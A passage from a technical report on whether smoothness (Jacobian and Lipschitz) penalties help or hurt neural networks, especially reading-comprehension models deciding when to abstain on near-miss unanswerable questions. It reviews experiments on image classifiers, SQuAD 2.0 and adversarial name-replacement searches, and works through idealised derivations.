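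The same effect makes the Jacobian norm a less reliable warning sign for individual inputs. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones. A network can be confident, and so have a low norm, whether or not its answer is correct. Novak and colleagues suggest that the norm could help estimate confidence, but a system that answers 1968 to the Davis question with 98% confidence would probably have a low norm on that question.

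### Flat near the data, steep between classes

Ordinary training already makes networks less sensitive to input changes in some regions than in others. Novak and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on MNIST 128 times and measured the average Jacobian norm along closed paths through the space of images. On a path through three training digits, the norm dropped sharply near each digit and rose in between. It rose higher between digits of different classes than between digits of the same class. On random paths far from any digit, it stayed roughly constant.

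This appears to conflict with Varga and colleagues' finding that slopes stay small between training points, but their clearest demonstration used a penalised network and a smooth one-dimensional function, which has no classes to separate. The MNIST result is moderately encouraging for abstention because it suggests that a network can learn to be steep between classes and flat elsewhere. Unanswerable questions could be one of those classes if the training data include enough of them. However, the digits on these paths were much further apart than a question and its near miss.

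Novak and colleagues warn against extending their conclusions to every task. They think lower sensitivity correlates with better generalisation because the correct label of a natural image rarely changes under a small perturbation, and they name weather forecasting as a task where this may not hold. Recognising unanswerable questions is arguably another such task, because a small edit can make an answerable question unanswerable.

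### Small Jacobian, large gap

MacDonald and colleagues looked for the same correlation in convolutional networks, the standard type for images at the time. They measured the gap in loss instead of accuracy and varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and several other settings. They compared the Jacobian norm with sharpness, a popular alternative that measures how steeply the loss curves when the weights change. The Jacobian norm tracked the gap better.

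The correlation reversed when MacDonald and colleagues trained ResNet18 at a constant learning rate of 0.1, the highest they tried. In this setting, larger batches produced a smaller Jacobian norm but a larger generalisation gap. This happened on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but not with VGG11. They attribute the reversal to the term $V_i$ in the bound. They measured the norm at training images, and if the Jacobian changes quickly nearby, those measurements underestimate how steep the network is. They speculate that ResNet18's skip connections, which carry a signal past some of the layers, make the Jacobian more variable at high learning rates, but they did not measure this variation.

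If this is right, these networks are flat at the training inputs and steep close by, like the staircase in the previous section. A low Jacobian norm on the training set would then be poor evidence of smoothness.

A clearer mismatch appears in an experiment that Hoffman and colleagues ran on the full CIFAR-10 training set:

| Training method | Test accuracy (%) | Jacobian norm on test images |
|---|---|---|
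| No regularisation | 76.8 | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 77.8 | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 80.7 | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 75.4 | 4.0 |
| All three combined | 78.6 | 5.2 |

The most sensitive network was the most accurate, and the least sensitive was the least accurate. This may be partly because the norm is computed from the scores, which dropout could enlarge without moving any decision boundary. Hoffman and colleagues also reused the penalty strength from their MNIST experiments without tuning it, so a weaker penalty might not have reduced accuracy. Even so, the table shows that reducing the Jacobian norm by a factor of almost 30 does not guarantee better generalisation.

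### What happens when researchers add a penalty

Only experiments that add a penalty, and leave the rest of the training unchanged, can show that it improves accuracy. The main ones on photographs date from 2016 to 2019:

| Experiment | Training images | Accuracy without penalty (%) | Accuracy with penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 300 | 26.6 | 30.0 |
| Varga and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 55.6 | 59.2 |
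| Sokolić and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 55.7 | 62.8 |
| Sokolić and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 71.8 | 78.7 |
| Varga and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 20,000 | 49.6 | 52.5 |
| Sokolić and colleagues, CIFAR-10 with augmentation | 50,000 | 93.3 | 94.3 |
| Hoffman and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| Varga and colleagues, TinyImageNet | 100,000 | 44.6 | 50.8 |

The TinyImageNet result still seems to fit the rule that the penalty helps most with little data. This reduced version of ImageNet has 200 classes with only 500 training images each, and Varga and colleagues used no augmentation.

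The gains are smaller on MNIST because there is less room for improvement. Compared with weight decay, Sokolić and colleagues' penalty raised accuracy from 94.0% to 96.0% with 1,000 training digits, but only from 99.1% to 99.35% with 50,000. Hoffman and colleagues found no statistically significant change on MNIST at any training set size.

The generalisation gap can make a penalty look more useful than it is, since a network that guessed at random would have no gap. When Sokolić and colleagues trained a ResNet on ImageNet without augmentation, a less computationally demanding, layer-wise version of their penalty reduced the gap from 61.5 to 23.8 percentage points. Lower training accuracy accounted for 30.3 points of this reduction, and higher test accuracy for only 7.4. Data augmentation alone raised test accuracy from 28.3% to 46.8%, and adding the penalty then raised it by less than one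 point.

Other simple methods produce some of the same benefit. Varga and colleagues also tried a confidence penalty, which discourages extreme probabilities and doesn't involve the Jacobian. It gave about three quarters of the Jacobian penalty's gain on their small CIFAR-10 training sets and about half on CIFAR-100. When their MNIST network used batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, the Jacobian penalty made almost no difference (96.89% against 96.94%).

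The penalty's strength, $\lambda$, also needs careful tuning. The best value was 0.03 on the small CIFAR-10 sets but 20,000 on TinyImageNet. For the CIFAR-10 experiments, Varga and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ on 10,000 labelled images, five times as many as they trained on. Someone with only 2,000 labelled images in total might choose a worse value and gain less.

The harm from a badly chosen penalty strength is clearest in their experiment with a sine curve. They trained a small network on 100 noisy samples of $\sin(5x)$, a function whose slope reaches 5. A penalty of strength 0.03 reduced the mean squared error to a tenth of its unpenalised value because it stopped the network from fitting the noise. At a strength of 10, the error was about 120 times the unpenalised value because the network had become too flat to follow the curve. Too much smoothing can therefore increase error even when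 every input has a correct answer.

### Noise, attacks and unfamiliar data

The evidence for a Jacobian penalty is stronger when the test images are altered. Hoffman and colleagues altered MNIST and CIFAR-10 images with random noise and with adversarial changes, which are small changes chosen to cause an error. On MNIST, networks trained with the penalty withstood both better than networks trained with weight decay or dropout. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar, except under one type of adversarial attack, where they were mixed. On ImageNet, the penalty helped against adversarial changes but made no visible difference against random noise.

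Hoffman and colleagues report that a stronger penalty can typically double the distance an image must move before the network misclassifies it, with little loss of accuracy on undisturbed images. This agrees with the margin argument. It also shows that the lower Jacobian norm did not come only from shrinking all the scores by the same factor, which would have left this distance unchanged.

The gains are smaller when the test data come from a new source. Hoffman and colleagues tested their MNIST networks on handwritten digits from the separate USPS dataset. The penalty raised accuracy from 80.4% to 81.3%, a gain within the margin of error, while weight decay raised it to 83.3%. Sokolić and colleagues trained networks on 50,000 images of hand gestures and tested them on people who were not in the training data. Accuracy was 45.1% with weight decay and 46.8% with the penalty, compared with more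 than 97% for either method on people in the training data.

In all of these tests, the correct answer stays the same when the input changes, so a network is right to keep its answer. It should not keep its answer on a near miss. If a penalty doubles how far the input must change before a reading system gives up its answer, the Davis question may fall within that distance, in which case the system will still answer 1968.

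None of these benchmarks would reveal the problem, because every input has an answer and the system must always give one. Suppose a penalty raises a reading system's accuracy on answerable questions from 90% to 93% but lowers its abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 75% to 50%. A benchmark with only answerable questions would show a gain of 3 points. On an equal mix of both kinds, accuracy would fall from 82.5% to 71.5%. These numbers are invented, and nothing in the experiments above suggests that the harm is this large, but those experiments could not have detected it.

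### Fine-tuned language models

The most relevant results for language come from JacHess, the penalty that Jukić and Šnajder apply to the slope and curvature of every layer. They fine-tuned several models, including Llama 2 and OPT models, on the GLUE tasks. JacHess raised the average score by 2 to 4.5 points over ordinary fine-tuning, depending on the model. It also did better than earlier penalties on the Jacobian or the Hessian.

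These gains are larger than those of image classifiers with plenty of training data. This may be because fine-tuning adapts a very large model using comparatively few labelled texts, and smoothness penalties also helped image classifiers most when they had little training data.

It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the Jacobian term. JacHess also penalises curvature, and it worked best with the strongest penalty on the smoothest layers and with extra unlabelled texts, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't use. The results are good evidence that this combination improves accuracy on GLUE, but weaker evidence that lower sensitivity helps in general.

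Jukić and Šnajder also found improvements under domain shift, where a model performs the same task on texts from a different source. This result is more favourable than the small gains on unfamiliar digits and gestures, but every text still has a correct label.

JacHess also improved calibration but, as with temperature scaling, this does not necessarily mean that confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones more reliably. Calibration on GLUE is also measured only on inputs that have a correct label. A model could be right on 90% of the GLUE texts it labels with 90% confidence, and still be 90% confident in the false claim that Jacksonville consolidated with Davis County in 1968.

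## Why can a uniform penalty harm inputs that have no answer?

A uniform penalty can harm a near miss such as the Davis question, because it discourages the sharp change in output that the question requires. In principle, a very smooth network can still answer and abstain correctly, and the harm arises only when smoothness conflicts with a fixed confidence threshold or with the training loss. Two small derivations, one for a pair of inputs and one for inputs along a line, show how this could happen. They describe idealised functions, so they don't measure the harm in a real network.

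### How much two margins can differ

Suppose an answerable input $x$ and an unanswerable input $x'$ lie a distance $d$ apart, and the answer margin $m$ has Lipschitz constant $L$. Then

$$|m(x)-m(x')|\;\le\;L\,d.$$

With $L=2$ and $d=0.5$, the two margins differ by at most 1. An even split gives +0.5 and −0.5. With one candidate answer, softmax turns these margins into answer probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38, so the network gets both questions right, but without much confidence. If training raises the first margin to +1, the second is at least 0, and the network no longer clearly abstains on the second question. If the first reaches +2, the second is at least +1, so the network assigns an answer probability of at least 0.73 to a question with no answer.

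*Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) uses the same inequality to decide when to abstain. The method assumes a limit $L$ on how fast the margins change between inputs, so a labelled input with a margin of at least $\gamma$ guarantees a positive margin for its class everywhere within a distance of $\gamma/L$. The system labels a new input only if every classifier that fits the known labels and obeys the limit agrees on its class. Otherwise, it abstains.

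Whether the system abstains can depend on $L$. Suppose the Duval question has a margin of 1, and the Davis question, 0.5 away, is unlabelled. With $L=1$, every permitted classifier has a margin of at least 0.5 on the Davis question, so the system answers it. With $L=3$, the classifiers can disagree, so the system abstains. Khosravani stresses that the guarantee covers agreement, which implies correctness only under further conditions. Assuming a small $L$ means assuming that no close pairs have different labels.

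### Smaller scores, same decisions

The pair bound limits the difference between two margins, but not their signs. If an unpenalised network has margins of +5 and −5 on the pair, $L$ must be at least 20. Dividing every score by 20 changes the margins to +0.25 and −0.25 and makes the Lipschitz constant 20 times smaller, but every decision at a threshold of zero stays the same.

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, use this argument to defend networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. They accept that such networks are less expressive when the outputs must match particular numbers, but not when only the class matters. They prove that a function with this constant can represent any boundary between two classes, as long as the classes do not touch. They also trained such a network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 training images with random labels. This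 does not measure accuracy on new images, but memorising random labels requires separating images that look alike.

*Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) states that any classifier without training errors must have a large Lipschitz constant if two training points from different classes are very close together. This is true only if the outputs have to differ by a fixed amount, as they did in MacDonald and colleagues' result on minimum steepness.

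A fixed confidence threshold sets a minimum size for the margins. If a system must give the answer a probability of at least 0.9 on the Duval question and at most 0.1 on the Davis question, its margins must be at least about +2.2 and at most about −2.2, which over a distance of 0.5 requires an $L$ of at least 8.8. A system with a smaller $L$ misses at least one of these two targets. If the network with margins of ±0.25 keeps a threshold of 0.9 from before it was smoothed, it abstains on both questions, because its answer probability on the Duval question is only 0.56. Retuning the threshold on separate data would solve this particular problem.

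Béthune and colleagues also analyse a classifier with a built-in reject option. It has two possible answers and gives one only when the size of its score reaches a fixed value $m$. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, two inputs can receive opposite answers only if they are at least $2m$ apart. If two inputs with different correct answers are closer than that, the classifier must abstain on at least one or get it wrong, even if both have clear answers. Béthune and colleagues suggest setting $m$ equal to the distance between the classes, but by this reasoning $m$ can be at most half that distance.

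A limit that allows the right decision on both questions can also cause harm during training, because cross-entropy keeps falling as margins grow, even after the decision is right. Suppose 90% of the training examples are the Duval question and 10% are the Davis question, again with $L=2$ and $d=0.5$. Margins of +0.5 for Duval and −0.5 for Davis get both right, with an average loss of 0.47. But the lowest loss under the limit is 0.24, with margins of +2.34 and +1.34, so the network answers the Davis question with a probability of 0.79. In this example, minimizing the loss makes the network abstain on the Davis question only if $L$ exceeds about 5.7.

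Béthune and colleagues found this effect in a toy experiment with two classes, each with 90% of its examples in a large cluster and 10% in a small one. They varied a constant that multiplies the scores inside the loss, which is equivalent to changing the Lipschitz limit. At low values, the network ignored the small clusters as noise, but it fitted them at high values. They conclude that poorly chosen loss settings explain much of the low accuracy that other researchers attribute to the limit itself. After tuning these settings, they reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small network.

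### An island of unanswerable inputs

A penalty trades smoothness against the training loss instead of setting a fixed limit. Dividing the scores by a constant does not avoid this tradeoff, because smaller scores fit the training targets worse.

Imagine that all inputs lie on a line, with training data spread evenly along it. The target $t$ is −1 (abstain) on an island of half-width $a$ and +1 (answer) everywhere else. Training finds the function $f$ that minimises

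$$\int \big(f(x)-t(x)\big)^2+\lambda f'(x)^2\,dx .$$

The best $f$ satisfies $f-\lambda f''=t$, and the solution is a weighted average of the targets:

$$f(x)=\int \frac{e^{-|x-y|/\sqrt\lambda}}{2\sqrt\lambda}\;t(y)\,dy .$$

The weights fall off over a distance of about $\sqrt\lambda$. At the centre of the island, a share $1-e^{-a/\sqrt\lambda}$ of the weight falls on targets of −1 and the rest on targets of +1, so

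$$f(\text{centre})=-1+2e^{-a/\sqrt\lambda}.$$

This is positive when $a$ is less than $0.693\sqrt\lambda$, and the network then answers everywhere on the island. The table uses $\lambda=0.01$, so the critical half-width is 0.069.

| Half-width of the island | Output at the centre | Share of the island on which the network abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.21 | 0% |
| 0.08 | −0.10 | 59% |
| 0.10 | −0.26 | 82% |
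| 0.20 | −0.73 | 99% |

The training data contain the island in every row, and the labels are correct. The network ignores the narrowest island because lowering the output there and raising it again would add more to the slope penalty than it would remove from the loss. The reduction in loss grows with the island's width, but the penalty for the two slopes doesn't. Adding more training examples around the island has the same effect as lowering $\lambda$ there, so a dataset with many near misses would offer some protection.

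Islands are easier to lose when they are narrow in several directions. For a ball in three dimensions, the same calculation gives a critical radius of $1.68\sqrt\lambda$, about 2.4 times the critical half-width on a line. The Davis question, however, stays unanswerable under almost any rewording, so its region is narrow in the direction of the county name but wide in others. A long strip like this behaves like the island on a line.

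The formula doesn't depend on which side is unanswerable. If the signs are swapped, the network abstains on a narrow answerable island. In the Jacksonville example, which set is narrower depends on how the questions are chosen. Only one county name makes the question answerable and thousands make it unanswerable, so the answerable set is the island if someone tries names at random. But if the training data are mostly ordinary questions with a few near misses, the near misses are the island. A uniform penalty could therefore cause too many answers in one dataset and too many abstentions in another.

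The example assumes that the penalty acts everywhere along the line, but a real Jacobian penalty acts only at training inputs. Hoffman and colleagues plotted slices through the input space of their digit classifier, coloured by predicted class. With the penalty, the region around each test image was typically larger because the boundaries had moved away from the data. The same movement could remove an island that has no training examples of its own.

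### Genuine exceptions and wrong labels

The averaging that removes an island is useful when classes overlap. Suppose 60% of the inputs in some region belong to one class and 40% to the other, with no pattern. An unpenalised network can memorise each training label and be almost certain everywhere. The smoothed function averages the targets and outputs about +0.2, a small margin that suits an ambiguous input. A confidence threshold would then make the network abstain there.

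A lone mislabelled example and a lone Davis question each enter the formula as a −1 among many +1s, so the penalty reduces the influence of both.

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2020) measured both sides of this trade-off in *Heteroskedastic and Imbalanced Deep Learning with Adaptive Regularization*. They swapped 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels between cats and dogs and between trucks and automobiles, and left the other six classes clean. They then penalised the derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's hidden layers, which is related to but not the same as a Jacobian penalty on the input.

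| Training method | Accuracy on noisy classes (%) | Accuracy on clean classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 68.6 | 93.6 |
| Strong uniform penalty | 77.5 | 92.3 |
| Uniform penalty, tuned | 75.3 | 94.1 |
| Strength varies by class | 80.7 | 94.5 |

The strong uniform penalty helped where labels were noisy and did slight harm where they were clean. A well-tuned uniform penalty was better than no penalty in both cases. None of the images required abstention.

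Cao and colleagues also derived the best penalty strength for different parts of a line, using an objective much like the one in the island example. The best strength rises with label noise and falls where the correct function bends sharply, which would protect an island. But sharp bends are hard to locate in high-dimensional data, so their practical method leaves them out and penalises noisy and rare examples most. Near misses may well be rare, and if the model predicts them poorly, their labels would seem noisy. The method could then put its strongest penalty on the questions that need a steep response.

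But rarity alone doesn't make a penalty harmful. When Cao and colleagues also cut the noisy classes to a hundredth the size of the clean ones, a tuned uniform penalty raised accuracy on the noisy classes from 18.9% to 36.7%. Unlike an island, which is narrow and has other labels on both sides, a rare class can occupy a wide region of its own.

Experiments with randomised smoothing give evidence that smoothing harms some classes much more than others. This technique adds random noise to an input many times and returns the most frequent prediction. It also averages over nearby inputs, although it is not a training penalty. On a line, an island keeps its label at the centre only if its half-width exceeds 0.67 times the standard deviation of the noise. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) prove that any bounded region shrinks and eventually vanishes as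 the noise grows. When they raised the standard deviation from 0.12 to 1.00 on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 67% to 22% on the worst class (cats) and from 92% to 68% on the best. This imbalance appeared even though the networks had trained on images with the same amount of noise.

### Penalties that reward extreme confidence

A penalty on the probabilities can be satisfied without making the margin any flatter. With one candidate answer and a null answer, the slope of the answer probability $p$ is

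$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla m .$$

*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) derives the general version of this factor for softmax. The factor shrinks as the network becomes confident, so training can lower the penalty by flattening the margin or by pushing $p$ towards 0 or 1 (saturation).

The Duval and Davis questions are 0.5 apart. If the margin falls at a constant rate between them and crosses zero halfway, a slope of 4 gives margins of +1 and −1, and the squared slope of the probability at each question is 0.62. A slope of 20 gives margins of +5 and −5, and the probability's squared slope drops to 0.018, so making the margin five times steeper cuts the penalty by 97%.

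The result is good for these two questions because the network separates them sharply. But a saturated network has a confidence near 1 almost everywhere, including on a new near miss that it gets wrong, so a confidence threshold does little to separate its wrong answers from its right ones.

Ordinary training already drives networks in this direction. Béthune and colleagues prove that if the cross-entropy of an unconstrained network approaches zero on its training set, its Lipschitz constant grows without limit and its probabilities approach 0 or 1. In their MNIST experiment, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data while accuracy stayed at about 99%. A penalty on the scores opposes this growth.

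Varga and colleagues report a related side effect of penalties on the loss. When they combined such a penalty with weight decay, strengthening the penalty made the weights larger, until the penalty became so strong that accuracy collapsed. Saturation would explain this, but they didn't test that explanation.

Saturation can also hide a network's steepness from adversarial attacks. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (2022) notes that attacks based on softmax outputs can fail when an output equals 1, and that computing the gradient from the scores is a practical solution. The same change works for a penalty, and only requires leaving the final softmax out of the general formula in Etmann's *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019). It needn't reduce accuracy. With 2,000 training digits, Varga and colleagues measured 97.8% accuracy with a penalty on the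 scores and 97.6% with one on the probabilities.

### Inputs far from the training data

A smooth network can be just as confident on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones. For example, a network with a constant margin of 5 has a Jacobian of zero everywhere, and it gives the same answer to every input with 99.3% confidence.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a more general result for ReLU networks, which divide the input space into finitely many regions and are linear within each. A straight path away from the origin eventually enters a region that extends forever, where each score changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have exactly the same rates, one score almost always exceeds the others by a growing margin, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

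Lowering the Lipschitz constant only increases the distance at which the network becomes highly confident. In the linear network from the first section, with $z_1=3x_1$ and $z_2=x_2$, confidence along the $x_1$ axis reaches 95% at a distance of about 1 from the origin. Dividing both scores by 10 moves that point to about 10. Hein and colleagues note that temperature scaling and reject options based on the output can't detect such distant inputs.

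The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. It also doesn't directly apply to most language models, because their attention and normalisation layers are not piecewise linear. On a bounded set of inputs, a strict enough Lipschitz limit can keep confidence low everywhere, but this also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. Feature collapse can also produce high confidence on unfamiliar inputs, including ones much closer to the training data than those the theorem describes.

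Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose scores are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. Because each bump shrinks towards zero away from its centre, every score is close to zero far from all the examples. The classes are then nearly equally likely, so confidence is low.

One method for ordinary networks adds noise images to the training data and trains the network to give every class the same probability on them. A stronger version searches near each noise image for the point where confidence is highest and lowers the confidence there. Both versions reduced confidence on noise images, and the stronger one also reduced it on photographs from unrelated datasets, with about the same accuracy on the original task. The method works because it specifies where confidence should be low, which a smoothness penalty does not.

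### Are real classes far enough apart?

A network can be smooth and still separate inputs with different labels if those inputs are always far apart. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether they are in four image datasets. They measured distance as the largest difference in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared the distance between the closest training images from different classes with the size of a typical adversarial change.

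| Dataset | Typical adversarial change | Closest pair with different labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two rows leave out a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images. In every dataset, the distance between the closest pair is at least three times the size of a typical adversarial change.

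Yang and colleagues then construct a function that separates classes at least $2r$ apart. It subtracts the input's distance to the nearest positive example from its distance to the nearest negative example, then divides the difference by $2r$. The function is at least +1 on every positive example and at most −1 on every negative one, and its Lipschitz constant is $1/r$. By the pair bound, no smaller constant would work, because a change of 2 over a distance of $2r$ requires a slope of $1/r$. For CIFAR-10, $1/r$ is about 9.4.

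They conclude that accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict, and that current training methods cause the observed trade-off. The methods that produced the smoothest networks also had large gaps between training and test accuracy, which dropout reduced. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly concludes that the hard part is learning robust classifiers that generalise, and emphasises the amount of training data.

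A proof that the right function exists doesn't guarantee that training will find it, and for language models the gap between what exists and what training finds can be very large. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) trained models with 145 million parameters on internet text. A model with a Lipschitz constant below 10 predicted 21% of the next tokens correctly. Matching the 39.4% of an ordinary model took a model whose upper bound was $10^{264}$. That model's true constant may be far smaller, because such bounds are loose. In exact arithmetic, dividing its scores by $10^{264}$ would bring its constant below 10 without changing its accuracy, but its probabilities would be almost equal for all tokens. Training with an ordinary loss therefore does little to favor such a model.

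Near misses also differ from the images that Yang and colleagues studied. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that standard image datasets are unusually clean and that some real dogs may look like cats. Datasets of unanswerable questions contain close pairs by design. The construction still works for these pairs, because "Duval" and "Davis" have different embeddings and the two questions are therefore a positive distance apart. However, the function has to be steeper when the questions are closer together.

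A bigger difference is that distance is a poor guide to meaning in text. For images, the changes a classifier should ignore are smaller than the distance to the nearest image of another class, so it can treat everything within a fixed radius the same way. Rewording the Duval question can change most of its words, while replacing Duval with Davis changes only one. If the rewording moves the embeddings further than the new name does, any radius around the original question that includes the rewording also includes the Davis question.

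## Do reading-comprehension models notice when a question loses its answer?

Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 abstain on most of its unanswerable questions, but they fail on many near misses that researchers select for difficulty. In 2020, a search through thousands of alternative names fooled BERT, then a widely used language model, on more than half of the questions it tried to answer. None of the reading models in these experiments had a Jacobian penalty, so the results show how models with ordinary training handle near misses. The closest thing to a direct test comes from a 2020 language model pre-trained with a different smoothness penalty. Its overall SQuAD 2.0 score rose, which counts against a general claim that smoothness penalties harm abstention.

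### The null score and the threshold

SQuAD 2.0 adds 53,775 unanswerable questions to the roughly 100,000 answerable ones in SQuAD 1.1. The unanswerable questions make up a third of the training set and half of the development set used for evaluation. The usual measure, F1, gives credit for word overlap with a reference answer. On an unanswerable question, abstaining scores 1 and any answer scores 0. The best system Rajpurkar and colleagues tested in 2018 reached an F1 of 66.3, compared with 89.5 for people and 48.9 for a system that always abstains. About half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible answer that the crowdworker who wrote the question had planted.

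BERT improved on these scores with a simple form of null answer. It reads the question and passage together and gives each token two scores, $s_i$ for being the first token of the answer and $e_i$ for being the last. The score of a candidate answer is the sum of its start and end scores. A special marker at the beginning of the input also gets two scores, $s_0$ and $e_0$, and their sum is the score of the null answer. BERT answers if

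$$\max_{i\le j}\,(s_i+e_j)\;-\;(s_0+e_0)\;>\;\tau .$$

The left side is the answer margin, and $\tau$ is a threshold that researchers tune on separate data to maximise F1.

Suppose the margin is 3 for the Duval question and 1 for the Davis question. With a threshold of 0, BERT answers both, but with a threshold of 2, it correctly answers only the Duval question. The same threshold applies to every question, though, so raising it to 2 also makes BERT abstain on any answerable question with a margin of 1.5. Smoothness limits how far apart the margins of two similar questions can be, and the closer the margins are, the narrower the range of thresholds that separates them.

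### Searching for a question that should have lost its answer

Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, looked for altered questions that BERT wrongly answers as before. Their search works as follows:

1. Take a question that the model answers, and record the probability of its answer.
2. Replace a name in the question with random names of the same type, such as other places or other people.
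3. Run the model on each altered question. If one of them gives the original answer a higher probability than before, stop and count a success.
4. Otherwise, keep the five most promising versions and replace another name, for up to six rounds.

A second version of the search replaces ordinary words with others of the same part of speech. At the largest budget, the search tries 256 replacements at a time and runs the model up to 7,680 times per question.

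In one example, BERT correctly answered "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?" with "San Mateo" at 98% confidence. The search found an unanswerable version of the question that raised BERT's confidence in "San Mateo" to 99%. In another question, about which city in Victoria is called the cricket ground of Australia, replacing "Australia" with "the Delhi Metro Rail Corporation Limited" raised the probability of "Melbourne" from 63% to 75%.

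At the largest budget, replacing names succeeded on 54.7% of questions for BERT Large and 34.5% for RoBERTa, a similar model pre-trained for longer on more text. Replacing ordinary words succeeded on up to 95% of questions, but many of the altered questions made no sense or still had the same answer. Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 successes of each kind and found that 84% of the name replacements and 51% of the word replacements were valid, meaning that the new question needed a different answer or none. If the 84% rate held for all successful name replacements, BERT Large would have failed on a valid one for about 46% of questions.

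These are worst-case rates, so they don't measure how often a single random name change would fool the model. The same BERT model abstained on 76.0% of the unanswerable questions that crowdworkers wrote. Its F1 was 76.5, while a pilot version trained on all the data reached 81.4, and more accurate models tended to be less vulnerable.

The criterion would also be a poor way to judge a smoothness penalty. The search requires the probability to rise, by any amount, so a network whose output never changed would have an error rate of zero, while one whose output changed only slightly could have a very high rate. Neither network would abstain when the question lost its answer. A fair test would count how often the network keeps its answer after a valid change.

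Questions with place names were especially vulnerable. Welbl and colleagues suggest that this is because word embeddings place countries and similar entities close together, so a model may have trouble telling them apart. They didn't measure the distances, but if they are right, replacing one place name with another changes the network's input only slightly, and a smoothness penalty would make it harder for the network to respond strongly to that change.

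### Why the decisive word can have so little effect

In an earlier experiment, *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word of a question for as long as the model gave the same answer. It estimated a word's importance by multiplying the word's embedding by the derivative of the model's confidence with respect to that embedding. This method uses the input-output Jacobian to predict the effect of deleting the word.

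The shortened questions averaged 2.3 words. When "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People could seldom answer the shortened questions, and their F1 fell from 80.6 to 31.7.

One example closely resembles the Jacksonville pair. A passage describes where two football teams practised, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The first word deleted was "Broncos", which was ranked as least important by the derivative. Without it the question has no definite answer, yet the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9. Confidence was still about 0.9 for "Where did practice Super", and dropped to between 0.4 and 0.5 only after "Where" was deleted.

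So even without a smoothness penalty, a network's output can be nearly flat along the changes that determine whether a question has an answer. The derivatives can also be misleading, because deleting a word often sharply changed the importance of the remaining words. In another question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one other word was deleted. A small derivative at one input is therefore weak evidence that a word would still be unimportant after the question is edited.

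These results are weak evidence about abstention, because Feng and colleagues used the older SQuAD 1.1 and a model with no null answer. The model had to choose something from the passage, and its training data had no questions like "did". When they continued training with a term that rewards uncertainty on shortened questions, the average length of the shortened questions rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall.

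A model may learn to disregard "Broncos" because the rest of the question is often enough to find the answer. If a passage contains only one date, a model can answer any "when" question about it without reading the names in the question. Welbl and colleagues tested this explanation by training BERT on passages with only one candidate answer of the right type and testing it on passages with several. On questions with numerical answers, F1 was 48.0, compared with 80.5 when the training passages resembled the test passages. Adding altered, unanswerable questions to the one-candidate training data raised F1 to 58.9. This suggests that some undersensitivity comes from training data in which the model never needs the decisive word.

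### Training on altered questions

The most direct remedy is to label altered questions as unanswerable and train on them. Welbl and colleagues tried this with random name replacements and with replacements their search found. The table gives results for BERT Large on SQuAD 2.0.

| Added training questions | Questions with a successful attack (%) | Accuracy on unanswerable questions (%) | F1 on answerable questions | Overall F1 |
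|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 76.0 | 77.1 | 76.5 |
| Random replacements | 18.9 | 80.7 | 72.2 | 76.5 |
| Replacements from the search | 28.3 | 77.1 | 76.4 | 76.7 |

Random replacements reduced the attack rate by almost two thirds. The rate was still only 20.7% with names that were absent from the added questions, against 51.7% for ordinary training, so the model did not simply memorise the names. But while the model did better on unanswerable questions, it lost almost five points on answerable ones. Raising the threshold $\tau$ would produce a similar trade-off. It probably wouldn't reduce the attack rate as much, because the search compares probabilities before and after the change, and these don't depend on $\tau$.

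The trade-off did not appear for the smaller BERT Base on NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles. Its vulnerability fell from 37.3% to 20.8%, and it did slightly better on both kinds of question.

Gautam, Zhang and Klakow (2023), in *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English*, got a larger overall gain by choosing the replacement name from the same passage. F1 on SQuAD 2.0 rose from 81.2 to 83.6 for BERT Large but barely changed for RoBERTa Large, which started at 88.8. Performance on answerable questions again fell, but adding only 5,000 altered questions gave most of the gain with only a small drop.

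Wrong labels may explain part of the loss. In a human evaluation, altered questions from this method scored 0.78 for unanswerability on a scale from 0 to 1, while those from crowdworkers scored 0.83. For example, the method changes "Chopin's father married who?" to "Chopin's mother married who?" and labels the new question unanswerable, though the same sentence answers both. A model that learns to abstain on such questions will also abstain on some ordinary ones.

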